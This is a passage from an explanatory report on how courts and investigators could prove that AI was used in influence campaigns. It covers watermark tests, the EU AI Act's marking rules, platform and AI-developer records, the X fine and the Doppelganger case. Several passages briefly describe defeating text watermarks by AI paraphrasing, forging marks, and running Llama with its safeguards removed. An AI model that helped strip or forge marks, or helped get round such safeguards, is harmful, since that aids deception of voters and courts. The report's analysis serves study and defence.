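None of the four results identifies the operator. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, so finding it on all 400 accounts would show only that they may have used the same popular product. A file record can be slightly more useful if it includes the name of the AI system and the time of creation, which the EU code encourages. An investigator could then ask the developer which customer made the file at that time, but the answer would come from the developer's logs, if it kept them.

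### A test against courtroom standards

Tamim and Khan asked whether three text watermarks would meet the *Daubert* factors and the forensic process published by NIST, the US standards agency. That process has four stages: collecting the evidence, examining it, analysing it and reporting the result. They tested KGW, Unigram (a related method that keeps the same favoured words throughout) and an open-source version of SynthID-Text.

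For each method, a language model wrote 30 watermarked texts from 15 prompts. A small AI model then paraphrased them repeatedly, and the researchers kept 846 rewrites that stayed close to the original meaning. They also checked paraphrased human writing to measure false matches.

| Result | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text (open-source version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked texts detected before any rewriting | 9 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
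| Rewrites of detected texts that lost the mark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Human-written controls wrongly matched | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |
| Forensic Readiness Score | 37 of 60 | 40 of 60 | 35 of 60 |

The researchers devised the Forensic Readiness Score themselves. It awards up to five points on each of 12 criteria, including robustness, known error rates, peer review and documentation. A method must also pass three gates: its error rates must be documented, an attack must not raise the detection score in 20% or more of cases, and the results must be repeatable. A method that scores at least 40 points and passes all three gates counts as conditionally ready for forensic use.

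Unigram scored just enough points to qualify, although it missed 25 of its 30 texts and none of the texts it detected kept the mark after rewriting. Tamim and Khan accept that this shows the limits of scoring by points. A judge should be wary of any expert who offers a points total instead of the error rates.

They concluded that, under *Daubert*, all three methods are testable and peer-reviewed but lack a stable error rate and controlling standards. Researchers accept the methods, but forensic practitioners do not yet.

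The texts in the test were only 50 tokens long, which made the watermarks harder to detect. Two of the detectors required a z of 4, which, with the settings in the earlier example, takes 25 favoured words out of 50 but only 75 out of 200. Tamim and Khan cite a larger evaluation, WaterPark, in which SynthID-Text detected 99.8% of watermarked texts when they were unaltered but 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. Tamim and Khan's removal figures also rest on few original texts. The 100 KGW rewrites that lost the mark all came from 9 texts, and even if none of 9 independent texts kept its mark, the true survival rate could still be above 25%.

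Tamim and Khan are wrong that a defence lawyer could destroy the prosecution's evidence by paraphrasing a watermarked text in court and demonstrating that the new version shows no watermark. The new version is a different text. The original still carries the watermark, and the odds of a human producing that watermark by chance haven't changed. The experiment does prove that a negative result is almost meaningless if somebody may have rewritten the text.

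False matches matter far more to an accused person than missed watermarks. The SynthID-Text detector recognised 20% of its own watermarked texts and wrongly matched 5.4% of the human-written controls, including a standard typing-test sentence. A match was therefore less than four times as likely for a watermarked text as for a human one, which would be poor evidence in any court. However, the result applies to short texts and an open-source implementation, and does not show how Google's own system performs.

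A watermark may also be present in text that the developer's system did not write. Tamim and Khan cite research in which models trained on watermarked output inherited traces of the mark, and in which attackers forged marks. An operator could use forgery to discredit a real document by making it look machine-made. A party who alleges forgery should still have to give specific grounds, as courts have required of people who claim that evidence is a deepfake.

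### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-made. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that came onto the market on or after that date. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July set a deadline of 2 December 2026 for older systems, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

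The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show another way that their marking is adequate. The European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the section for providers by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Under the code, images, audio and video need both a signed record and a hidden watermark. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the criteria for the signed record. Plain text cannot carry a signed record, so it needs only a watermark. The code exempts "very short text", which Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reads as anything under 200 tokens. Most posts and comments in an influence campaign would be shorter than that, so a company could follow the code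 and still leave them unmarked.

Several other provisions could help an adjudicator:

- Companies must offer a way to check for their marks, and police, regulators, journalists and researchers get free access without limits on volume.
- A user can download a signed result that includes a timestamp and a hash of the item, so a court can confirm which file the tool checked and when.
- Companies must measure error rates on varied samples, including material from outside their own systems. The code asks for "low" rates without setting a number.
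- By 2 February 2027, companies must make their watermark checkers work together, so that an investigator doesn't have to guess which developer to ask.

The code would not make a signed result conclusive. The signature shows that the company's tool returned "match found" for a particular file, but the reliability of that result depends on error rates that the company measures itself.

### The dispute over Claude's watermark

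Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026 and applied it worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to Europe. As a result, a watermark introduced because of European law can be used as evidence in an American trial. The company has since extended marking to many older models, but warns that six of them may not mark text reliably under some settings. An expert who finds no mark needs to know which model the suspect might have used and when Anthropic began marking that model's output.

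Writers and small businesses objected that the mark would make them look as if they were passing off AI work as their own, even if Claude had only polished their drafts. A developer, Guillaume Meyer, released a tool that he said could remove it. Edwards, a specialist in internet law, argues that neither the objection nor the tool puts Anthropic in breach of Article 50. The law requires only what is technically feasible, and it does not forbid marking text that a person wrote and an AI edited.

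Anthropic says that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and calls a match "not fully conclusive". It also says that light editing probably leaves the watermark detectable and that a complete rewrite destroys it, though it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. This is a fair point if a person does the rewriting. But if an operator has a second AI system rewrite the text, the result is still entirely AI-made and may carry no detectable watermark.

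Few people can check for the watermark themselves, because AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*). Anthropic's free tool for checking file records is open to anybody, but its text checker is in private preview for groups such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers. Defence lawyers are not among the listed groups. Police could therefore bring to trial a match that the accused cannot test unless a qualifying researcher agrees to help or the judge orders access.

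### Watermarks before an adjudicator

There is no well-known ruling in which an adjudicator relied on an AI watermark to find that a campaign used AI. Neither Edwards nor Tamim and Khan cite one, and both discuss courtroom use as still to come. A trial court may have accepted such evidence without publishing its reasons.

If the pension candidate offered a watermark result in a US federal court, Rule 901 would again be easier to satisfy than Rule 702, where the error rate would be the main difficulty. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose requiring a likelihood ratio of at least 10 under Rule 901, but the rule sets no such number.

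Anthropic's two public explanations of its watermark do not give a false-match rate. An independent expert could estimate one for a court without the secret key by submitting a few thousand human texts of the same length and language as the disputed one, mixed with texts Claude is known to have written, and counting the mistakes. With 3,000 human texts and no false matches, the expert could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000. That is a much weaker claim than 1 in 450,000, but it comes from testing the actual product and does not depend on the developer's assumptions.

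## Platform and AI company records

A watermark match can show which company's system probably produced a text, but not which customer requested it. Identifying that customer requires records from the platform that carried the posts and the developer whose AI generated them, both of which hold much more information than the public can see.

### What a platform holds

Anybody can look up an account's name, posts and follower count. The platform's staff can also see how the owner signed up, where and on what device the owner logs in, and who paid for any advertisements.

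| Record | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up details | Coordination, attribution | Operators invent names and rent phone numbers |
| Login (IP) addresses | Coordination, attribution | Thousands of strangers can share one address |
| Device identifiers | Coordination | Software can imitate many separate phones |
| Payments | Attribution, including the sponsor | The payer may be a go-between, as Kramer's father was |
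| Posting software and timing | Coordination, AI-run accounts | Ordinary scheduling tools leave similar patterns |
| Original uploaded file | AI-made content | The platform may keep only its compressed copy |
| Recommendation logs | Consequence: how many people saw a clip, and why | Exposure doesn't prove that anyone changed their vote |
| Removed accounts | Coordination | The reasons for removal are the platform's own conclusions |

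These records are much stronger together than alone. Suppose 300 of the 400 accounts in the pension case logged in through one VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address. This is weak evidence, because thousands of unconnected people may use the same VPN. If the 300 accounts also ran on six phones, with 50 on each, the coordination claim would be nearly proved, though the investigator would still not know who owned the phones.

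Public labels such as X's blue checkmark are a poor substitute for these records. The checkmark once meant that staff had confirmed who an account belonged to, but X now sells it to subscribers. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports the European Commission's calculation that X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. A checkmark on one of the 400 accounts would be little evidence that a real person of that name ran it.

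The company certificate that authenticates computer records in American courts covers only what the company knows. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Facebook could at most certify that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times. Prosecutors needed, and had, other evidence of who wrote the messages.

### Records for a criminal investigation

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act sets a different threshold for each kind of record. A subpoena, which a prosecutor can usually issue without a judge, is enough to obtain a subscriber's name, login times, network addresses and means of payment. For other records about an account, such as whom the user messaged, a judge must find reasonable grounds to believe that they are relevant to the investigation. Investigators generally need a warrant, which requires probable cause, to read private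 messages. While they apply, they can require a company to preserve its existing records for 90 days, renewable once.

A candidate who sues on her own has fewer options. The Act bars platforms from handing the contents of messages to private litigants. She can subpoena sign-up and login records, but many American courts won't unmask an anonymous speaker until the claimant produces evidence for her claim. She may therefore have to gather much of her evidence without those records.

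The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from 18 August 2026, gives police and prosecutors a faster way to get data from providers in other member states. Authorities can send an order directly to the provider's representative, and the provider has 10 days to hand over the data, or 8 hours in an emergency. Requests through the other country's authorities could take 120 days, and requests to countries outside the EU averaged about ten months. An emergency means an imminent threat to somebody's life or safety, so a fake clip in the last week of a campaign would rarely qualify.

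A prosecutor investigating any offence can order the disclosure of data that identifies a user. Only a judge can approve an order for messages or other data on an account's traffic, and the offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The French offence of diverting votes with false news carries one year, so a French investigator could learn who had registered the 400 accounts but could not read their private messages. The investigator could ask for both if the offence were supplying false information in the service of a foreign power, which carries seven years.

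The regulation covers only criminal cases, so an election court or a candidate can't use it. It may not cover every AI company either. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other, or for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A chatbot keeps its users' conversations, but its developer could argue that storage is incidental to generating answers.

### Records for regulators and researchers

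The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets the European Commission request information from the largest platforms or demand it by formal decision, interview staff, inspect premises and order a company to preserve documents. In January 2025, it ordered X to keep internal documents on changes to its recommendation algorithm for the rest of the year. A company that gives incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission uses these powers to decide whether a platform has met its duties, so its case can end without a finding about who ran an influence campaign.

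Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two further routes to platform data. Under Article 40(12), they can ask a platform directly for public data in a form they can analyse in bulk. Under Article 40(4), approved researchers can get internal data. Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* explains that a national regulator, the digital services coordinator, must approve them. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is Ireland for many of the largest platforms, requests the data.

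| Route | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| US subpoena | Prosecutor, grand jury or litigant's lawyer, with a judge if the company objects | Date stated in the subpoena |
| US warrant | Judge | Date stated in the warrant |
| EU e-Evidence order | Prosecutor for identity data, judge for messages | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |
| DSA information request | European Commission | Set in each request |
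| DSA Article 40(4), internal data | National coordinator | 80 working days to decide, after which the platform has 15 days to ask for changes |
| DSA Article 40(12), public data | The platform, then a court if it refuses | "Without undue delay" |

Neither research route can be used to gather evidence for a lawsuit. Researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, so the pension candidate could not hire a researcher to collect it for her. A researcher who had studied the network independently could publish the results, and a court might read them or call the researcher as a witness. The Commission has left open how far the restriction extends to what researchers later do with their findings (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

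### The €120 million fine on X

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025. It fined X €45 million for the checkmark, €35 million for a defective advertising archive and €40 million for obstructing researchers.

X approved no research applications before 26 January 2024, five months after Article 40(12) took effect. In May 2024 it was accepting 4.7% of applications. Marsh and Seiling recount that X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time, and that it often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the applicant on another. It turned away researchers based outside the EU and prohibited scraping, the automated collection of public posts. The Commission found that X had broken the law on eligibility, its review process, the volume of data and scraping, but not on how long access lasted.

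The advertising archive matters to anyone looking for a sponsor, but an independent study found that it contained only 58% of the advertisements a sample of French users had seen, probably because advertisements from suspended or deleted accounts had disappeared. Operators of influence campaigns are especially likely to lose their accounts, so an advertisement's absence from the archive was poor evidence that it never ran. Searching the archive also required the advertiser's account name.

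Critics in Washington call the decision against X censorship. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) describes the findings as a pretext for punishing a platform that defends free speech. It also objects that X, an American company, would have to give American data to researchers anywhere in the world. The Commission says the DSA is "content-agnostic", and none of the three findings depends on what anyone posted. Jackson and Szóka respond to the objection about American data in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision* (2026). They argue that X fell short by rejecting American researchers who wanted to study European risks, and that X sells the same public posts to paying customers.

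The committee is partly right about the reach of the law. The Commission rejected X's view that research must concern only the EU, so a study comparing elections in several countries could include American posts. But the committee is wrong to call those posts "back-end" data, because any user could read them and customers could buy access for $5,000 a month.

X's procedural complaints are more serious for a court. It objects that its lawyers had only five days to inspect more than 3,800 confidential documents, on computers that didn't work and with Commission staff watching. It also objects that the Commission relied on notes of informal interviews instead of sworn testimony. In a statement quoted by Bitdefender, X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial". The Commission responds to these complaints in its decision.

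How much they matter will depend on which evidence the findings need. Fabbri points out that outsiders could reproduce most of the results without confidential documents, for instance by searching the archive. The figures on applications came from X's own files, which its lawyers could read at any time. The complaint is stronger for the interviews with researchers, because X could not cross-examine them.

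The EU's General Court received three appeals on 16 February 2026, from X's companies, X.AI Holdings and Elon Musk personally, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission has "a lot of evidence at our disposal" and will leave the decision to the court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

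X has promised free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping. The national regulators' joint board judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weak auditing. The Commission still accepted it on 16 July 2026 after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to carry it out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). By then, a researcher whom X ignored in late 2023 will have waited more than three years for a working system.

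### Democracy Reporting International v. X

Researchers can also go to court, although an election may be over before they get an answer. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin nonprofit, sued X for public data to study the German election of February 2025, and the Berlin Regional Court first ordered X to provide it. According to heise online's *Data access for researchers*, the court lifted the order after a hearing in May because DRI had waited too long to sue for the case to count as urgent, although it accepted that the DSA gave DRI a claim to the data.

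DRI moved faster for the Hungarian election of 12 April 2026. It applied to X for data on 5 November 2025, X refused on 12 December, and DRI sued five days later. A different judge of the Regional Court dismissed the case, ruling that German courts had no jurisdiction over X's Irish company. On 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court overturned that decision and ordered X to provide the data until 30 June, without quotas.

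X argued that only individuals could be researchers, and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. The judge held that the DSA covers organisations, including those with political goals. On jurisdiction, the judge treated a refusal of data as similar to a civil wrong, for which a claimant can sue where the harm occurs. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, who work for DRI and the group that helped it sue, stress in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (2026) that few researchers could afford to litigate in Ireland.

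DRI won 104 days after it applied to X and 54 days before the vote. The ruling was interim, and other German courts may decide differently. It covered only public data: posts, media, likes, reposts and profile details. A researcher could use this data to show that the 400 accounts posted the same clips within minutes of each other, but not to identify the phones or login addresses they used.

Such researchers also face greater risk than before. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on a former EU commissioner and four disinformation researchers two weeks after the fine, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Decision Behind €120M Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers*. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues add that the House committee published European researchers' names unredacted. An adjudicator who needs an independent expert on a platform may find fewer people willing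 to testify.

### What the research interfaces leave out

Approved researchers may still get incomplete data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an experiment around the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. The researchers ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok, recorded everything the apps delivered to them, and then requested the same posts through the official research interfaces.

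Meta's interface left out 49% of the Instagram posts because it excludes accounts with too few followers. On TikTok, 18% to 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was roughly double for political content. Some of the unavailable posts had already received millions of views. The interfaces also dropped most of the technical information attached to each post, including labels marking it as AI-made.

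An expert who relied on such an interface would probably undercount a fake network, since its accounts tend to be small, new and soon removed. If the 400 accounts had 30 followers each, the Instagram tool might return none of their posts. A judge should ask any expert who reports "no evidence of coordination" whether the data included small and deleted accounts.

### What AI developers record

An AI developer's log links a customer's account to its prompts, the system's answers and the time of each. If one account requests 400 comments on pensions at 9 a.m. and those comments appear under 400 different names by 10 a.m., the log would be better proof than any detector's result that AI wrote them. It would also support a claim of coordination, because one customer generated the comments of 400 supposed strangers. Payment and login details might then lead to a person.

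Developers publish some of what they find in threat reports:

- Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of the use of its Gemini model by influence operations. In February 2026 it described operators from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia who used Gemini to make propaganda.
- Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 invented personas on Facebook and X. Claude decided when each account should comment, like or share. This is direct evidence of AI-run accounts, which is hard to get from the posts themselves.
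- OpenAI has published such reports since 2024, including several on operations that wrote social media comments in bulk.

An investigator has to ask for the underlying logs quickly because OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. Some business customers can arrange for it to keep no record at all. A court can order a company to preserve logs it would otherwise erase, as a federal magistrate judge in New York did in a copyright case against OpenAI in May 2025. That duty lasted until September. Congress can also demand company records, and in November 2025 the House committee subpoenaed OpenAI for its communications with foreign governments.

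### Can a threat report be evidence?

In February 2026 OpenAI described an account that it linked to a person in Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports described hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts.

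OpenAI's investigators compared those reports with what had appeared online. The user had written about faking a dissident's death with an invented obituary and photographs of a gravestone, and false rumours of that death had spread in 2023. Hashtags attacking Takaichi also appeared in late October. OpenAI did not publish the user's name, the full logs or the login records that might let outsiders check the link to law enforcement.

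A prosecutor in an American court could try to use this material in three ways.

American courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true, but they make an exception for routine business records. OpenAI could certify its logs to prove that the account sent a certain text at a certain time. That would not prove that the text was true, and an official reporting to superiors has reasons to exaggerate. The user's own words would be admissible against the user only after the prosecutor had shown who was typing.

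An OpenAI investigator could testify about how the team matched the status reports to real posts and why it suspected law enforcement. The suspicion about law enforcement is an expert inference and would have to satisfy Rule 702. The defence could cross-examine the investigator about other explanations, which might require OpenAI to reveal detection methods it prefers to keep secret.

The published report on its own is the weakest option. Employees wrote it for the public, and it mixes logs with conclusions, so a judge would probably exclude it as proof at trial. It could still serve as a lead and help justify a warrant, because a judge can find probable cause from hearsay. An EU sanctions authority could count it as one indication among several, and a regulator might use it as the FCC used Pindrop's website.

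The report is better evidence of coordination than of AI use. According to OpenAI, the operation produced much of its content with other tools. Even with all of OpenAI's logs, a prosecutor would need other evidence to prove that AI had made a particular post.

### Models that leave no log

Some developers release a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer. The prompts and answers never leave that computer, so the developer has no record of them to give a court. At most, the site that hosted the file may have a record of the address that downloaded it, but that may not identify the user because people can share copies.

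Some influence operators already run their own copies of AI models. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future concluded in 2025 that the fake news network linked to John Mark Dougan, whom the EU later sanctioned, was using its own copies of Meta's Llama 3 model with the safeguards removed. The network had earlier relied on OpenAI's models, and some of its articles contained leftover fragments of the instructions to the AI.

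Police who seize an operator's computer may also find the model, saved conversations and drafts of the posts. Many operators rent computing power, and the rental company will have billing and login records. But investigators must identify the operator before they know which computer to seize, and a developer's log can help them do that. Law enforcement therefore learns most from operators who use commercial products carelessly, and the published threat reports probably over-represent them.

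### When the company is under investigation

A platform that reports a large fake network on its own service may be admitting that it broke the law. TikTok had this conflict of interest when it told the Commission, which was investigating it, that it had found no evidence of an alleged network behind a Romanian presidential candidate. An AI developer has a different bias, because reporting banned accounts makes its safeguards look effective. Both may be honest, but each chooses what to look for, how to define it and what to publish.

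Outside audits are only a partial remedy because the platform hires the auditor. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of DSA audits. Platforms can also refuse simple data requests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked every major platform for its 1,000 most-viewed posts under Article 40(12), and all refused, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's X Fine Isn't a Threat to Free Speech*.

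An adjudicator can test a company's records against a sample that the company did not select. The study of French advertisements did this by comparing what users had seen with what X's archive contained, and the test accounts on Instagram and TikTok did the same for posts. If a platform denies that the 400 accounts were connected, a judge could ask for the accounts' login records and have an independent expert analyse them.

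Investigators can also check two companies' records against each other. If an AI developer's log has a comment at 9:02 and the platform's log has the same comment at 9:04 under an invented name, neither company could easily have produced the match alone. The comparison works only if both companies kept their logs and a judge or prosecutor can obtain both. An operator can prevent it by running the model on their own computer, so that the developer has no log.

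## Proving who ran the campaign

Matching an AI developer's log with a platform's log identifies a customer account. The person who typed the prompts may have worked for a firm acting for a client, so identifying that person may not show who ordered the campaign.

### Operator, contractor, sponsor and beneficiary

| Role | In the pension case | Evidence that can identify them |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The people posting the clips from six phones | Device and login records, seized phones |
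| Contractor | The marketing firm that employs them | Staff lists, payroll, office computers |
| Sponsor | Whoever ordered or paid for the campaign | Contracts, payments, messages, witnesses |
| Beneficiary | The rival who gains votes | The content of the clips, polls |

If the candidate's rival gains three points in the polls after the pension clips appear, that is a reason to look at his campaign's accounts. But the gain can't help a judge decide who paid for the clips, because it would have been the same if a foreign government had paid, or a rich supporter had done so without telling him. English election law makes the accuser's task easier, because candidates answer for their agents' corrupt practices even if they knew nothing about them. The accuser must still prove that the people behind the clips were the candidate's agents, and strangers who decide to help him don't count as agents.

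The marketing firm may also rent its 400 accounts to anyone who pays. If the accounts praised a mattress in March and a cryptocurrency in April, the same phones and login addresses will turn up in both campaigns and in the pension one, because they belong to the firm. The shared phones therefore identify only the firm. Even if the accounts once spread Russian propaganda, that doesn't prove Russia paid for the pension clips. To find the client, an investigator needs the firm's contracts, its bank records or somebody who dealt with them.

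### The Doppelganger investigation

American investigators tried to trace every step of Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that copied the websites of real newspapers. Fake social media profiles posted links to a near-perfect copy of the Washington Post's site, where an article calling support for Ukraine a mistake appeared under a real reporter's name and photograph.

In September 2024 an FBI agent asked a federal judge in Pennsylvania for a warrant to seize 32 of the campaign's domains, which required showing only probable cause. According to the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), two Moscow companies, the Social Design Agency (SDA) and Structura, ran the copied sites, and a third organisation, ANO Dialog, ran invented news brands. The agent named Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff to President Putin, as the official directing all three.

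The case that the campaign's payments for domains before March 2024 were illegal depended on Kiriyenko's role. American law bars people from buying services from US companies for the benefit of somebody under US sanctions. The Treasury had sanctioned Kiriyenko in 2021 but did not sanction SDA and Structura until March 2024. For the sites that copied American newspapers' trademarks, the government had a second ground that did not depend on who sponsored them.

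### Technical traces

The domain sellers' records led to invented customers who hid behind rented servers, in one case at least three layers deep. The agent got further by looking for shared equipment, and found that five invented customers behind the news brands had used the same server. On at least four occasions, more than one of them used it at about the same time. Normally only the person who rents such a server, and anyone they let in, can use it, so the shared use links the five to each other but doesn't identify anyone.

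Browser cookies indicated that someone had used the same device for a named SDA employee's email account and for the address of an invented German news outlet. Even if several people shared an office computer, the cookies would still link the outlet to that office.

Technical traces can also go out of date. In July 2024 unknown people took over the main site of Reliable Recent News, one of Doppelganger's brands, renamed it Rotten Reliable News and used it to expose the campaign's methods. Anyone who looked up the site's owner later that summer would have found the campaign's opponents instead of its operators.

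An operator can also plant false traces. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained a fragment that imitated North Korean hackers' tools. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

The agent drew two weaker inferences. The first was that the campaign was run from Moscow, because most logins fell roughly within business hours there. But one invented customer bought domains at times ranging from 4:22 a.m. to 6:08 p.m. Moscow time, and Istanbul shares Moscow's time zone, as does Kyiv in summer. If 90% of campaigns run from Moscow showed such a pattern and 30% of all others did too, the pattern would only triple the odds that this one was run from Moscow. The second inference was that the layers of servers were typical of state-backed work. Ordinary criminals hide in the same way, and some of the campaign's internet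 addresses came from a criminal market.

The campaign continued after the seizures. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) tied twelve new sites to it by their features, narratives and connections to the seized domains. The connections are the strongest evidence, because the affidavit was public by then and anyone could have used it to imitate the features and narratives.

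### Errors in bot and coordination detection

Investigators without access to a platform's records often have to judge accounts by their public behaviour. For years many researchers used Botometer, a program that scored how much a Twitter account behaved like a bot. Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil reported in *The Rise and Fall of "Social Bot" Research* (2021) that it had labelled nearly half of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots, along with 12% of a group of Nobel laureates. They later inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots and found no bots among them.

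Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser (2020) ran the bot-detection tool Botometer for three months on 4,134 accounts they already knew to be human or automated. The tool was less accurate in German than in English. Its scores for the same account also changed over time, so an expert relying on it could in good faith have reported that an account was a bot one month and a person the next.

AI-written posts make it harder to prove who ran a campaign. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described 1,140 accounts on X that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found the network because its operator had carelessly posted some of ChatGPT's refusals. The AI-text detectors they tried could not distinguish these accounts from human ones.

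Coordination detectors look at groups of accounts, such as those that share the same link within seconds of each other. Luis Vargas, Patrick Emami and Patrick Traynor (2020) trained a program to tell state disinformation campaigns from ordinary Twitter communities. On new activity by campaigns it had already seen, its F1 score, which combines the share of campaign activity caught with the share of flags that are right, was 0.98 out of 1. The score fell to 0.71 on unfamiliar activity, mainly because the program flagged more genuine users.

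Genuine users also coordinate, as when party volunteers posting under their own names all paste the same message at eight o'clock because headquarters asked them to. If an expert testifies that the 400 accounts posted the clips within ten minutes, a judge should ask how often a football club's supporters or another party's volunteers do the same on that platform.

### Similar posts and the Mackey case

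Prosecutors faced this difficulty in a case that involved no AI. In November 2016 Douglass Mackey, who tweeted under a false name to 51,000 followers, posted two images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message, and shared a third. The voting rights statute that prosecutors used punishes only conspiracies, so they had to prove that he had agreed with other people to stop citizens from voting.

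The prosecutors' main evidence against Mackey came from a private chat group called the War Room, whose members had exchanged 12 messages and images about the scheme on 29 and 30 October. Mackey belonged to the group, and his images gave the same text number as at least one image posted there. A jury convicted him in 2023, after first telling the judge that it could not agree.

In *United States v. Mackey* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal. The War Room group received more than 600 messages a day, so the 12 messages at issue were about 1% of two days' traffic. No direct evidence showed that Mackey had seen them, and he had posted nothing in the group for two weeks. Prosecutors did not dispute that he had downloaded his two images from 4chan, a public message board where similar images had circulated for months. A member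 who had pleaded guilty testified to "kind of like a silent agreement", but he did not claim to have met or spoken to Mackey. Prosecutors had also told the jury that the third image showed two members of the group working together, but they later acknowledged that its author had not yet joined the group.

The judges accepted that a jury can sometimes infer an agreement from what people do, and that posting images precisely like those in the chat would have been some evidence of one. But War Room members had discussed making clear that only Clinton supporters could vote this way, so that Trump's voters would not stay at home. Mackey's images left that out and showed his usual avatar in a Trump cap, an odd choice for deceiving Clinton supporters. In *Challenging the Government's Proof of Conspiratorial Intent*, the law firm Patterson Belknap expects defendants in other conspiracy cases to cite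 the ruling when the evidence supports several common-sense explanations.

Prosecutors would have a much stronger case against the owners of the pension accounts if they could show 50 accounts on each phone. If they could show only 400 people with their own phones and the same clip, they would be in the same position as they were with Mackey.

### Language and content

Clumsy phrasing used to give foreign operators away, and translation bills could too. SDA's records included at least 27 invoices for translation, with file names that appeared to match headlines on the copied newspaper sites. An operator who uses an AI model can produce fluent German without a translator, so both clues may disappear. The operator can also ask the model to add mistakes typical of Russian speakers to frame somebody.

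Using a model may also leave evidence in its developer's records. The FBI agent traced five email accounts that people in the campaign had used to register with OpenAI, whose tools they used to write and edit articles and comments. One of the five had its language set to Russian and listed a Russian phone number. Cookies linked it to 37 other email accounts, almost all named after the campaign's news brands. This evidence supported the claims that the campaign used AI and that it was coordinated, and it tied the work to a Russian-speaking user, though not to an official.

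The opinions in a post are poor evidence of who wrote it. SDA planned posts that would sound like ordinary Germans or Americans, and real Germans and Americans hold many of the same views. A pensioner in Leipzig who opposes arming Ukraine could write the same comment as an SDA employee.

### Money

Payments can link an operator to a sponsor, but go-betweens often hide the connection. The FBI traced the cryptocurrency that had paid for many of the Doppelganger domains to an account whose owner had supplied Russian identity documents. He told American investigators in March 2024 that he was an exchanger who moved money for strangers and did not know where it came from. This evidence helped to show that the money came from abroad, as the money-laundering ground required, but not who had supplied it.

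Even a complete payment trail shows only that money moved. If the marketing firm received €80,000 from the rival's campaign for "digital services", the payment might have bought the 400 accounts or ordinary advertising. An investigator would want to compare the invoice dates with the dates of the clips and find out what else the firm delivered.

### Insiders and leaked documents

The strongest evidence in the Doppelganger affidavit came from inside SDA. Its founder, Ilya Gambashidze, took notes on at least 20 meetings at the Russian Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. In his notes on one meeting he wrote, "They are expecting fake news from us every day." Another document listed 15 publications about Doppelganger as attempts to counter "our narratives", which is close to an admission that SDA ran the campaign.

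The link to Kiriyenko is good but less direct. The man in charge appears in the notes as "SVK", and the agent identified him as Kiriyenko from the initials of his full name, the setting and the authority he exercised. At a trial, the defence could argue that "SVK" was someone else, but it would have to find another man with those initials who gave instructions at such meetings.

Contractors have a reason to exaggerate their results. The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that SDA misled its funders about how well its campaigns worked. SDA described Western countries as "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project", citing critical press coverage. Its documents are therefore much better evidence of who gave orders than of how many people the campaign persuaded.

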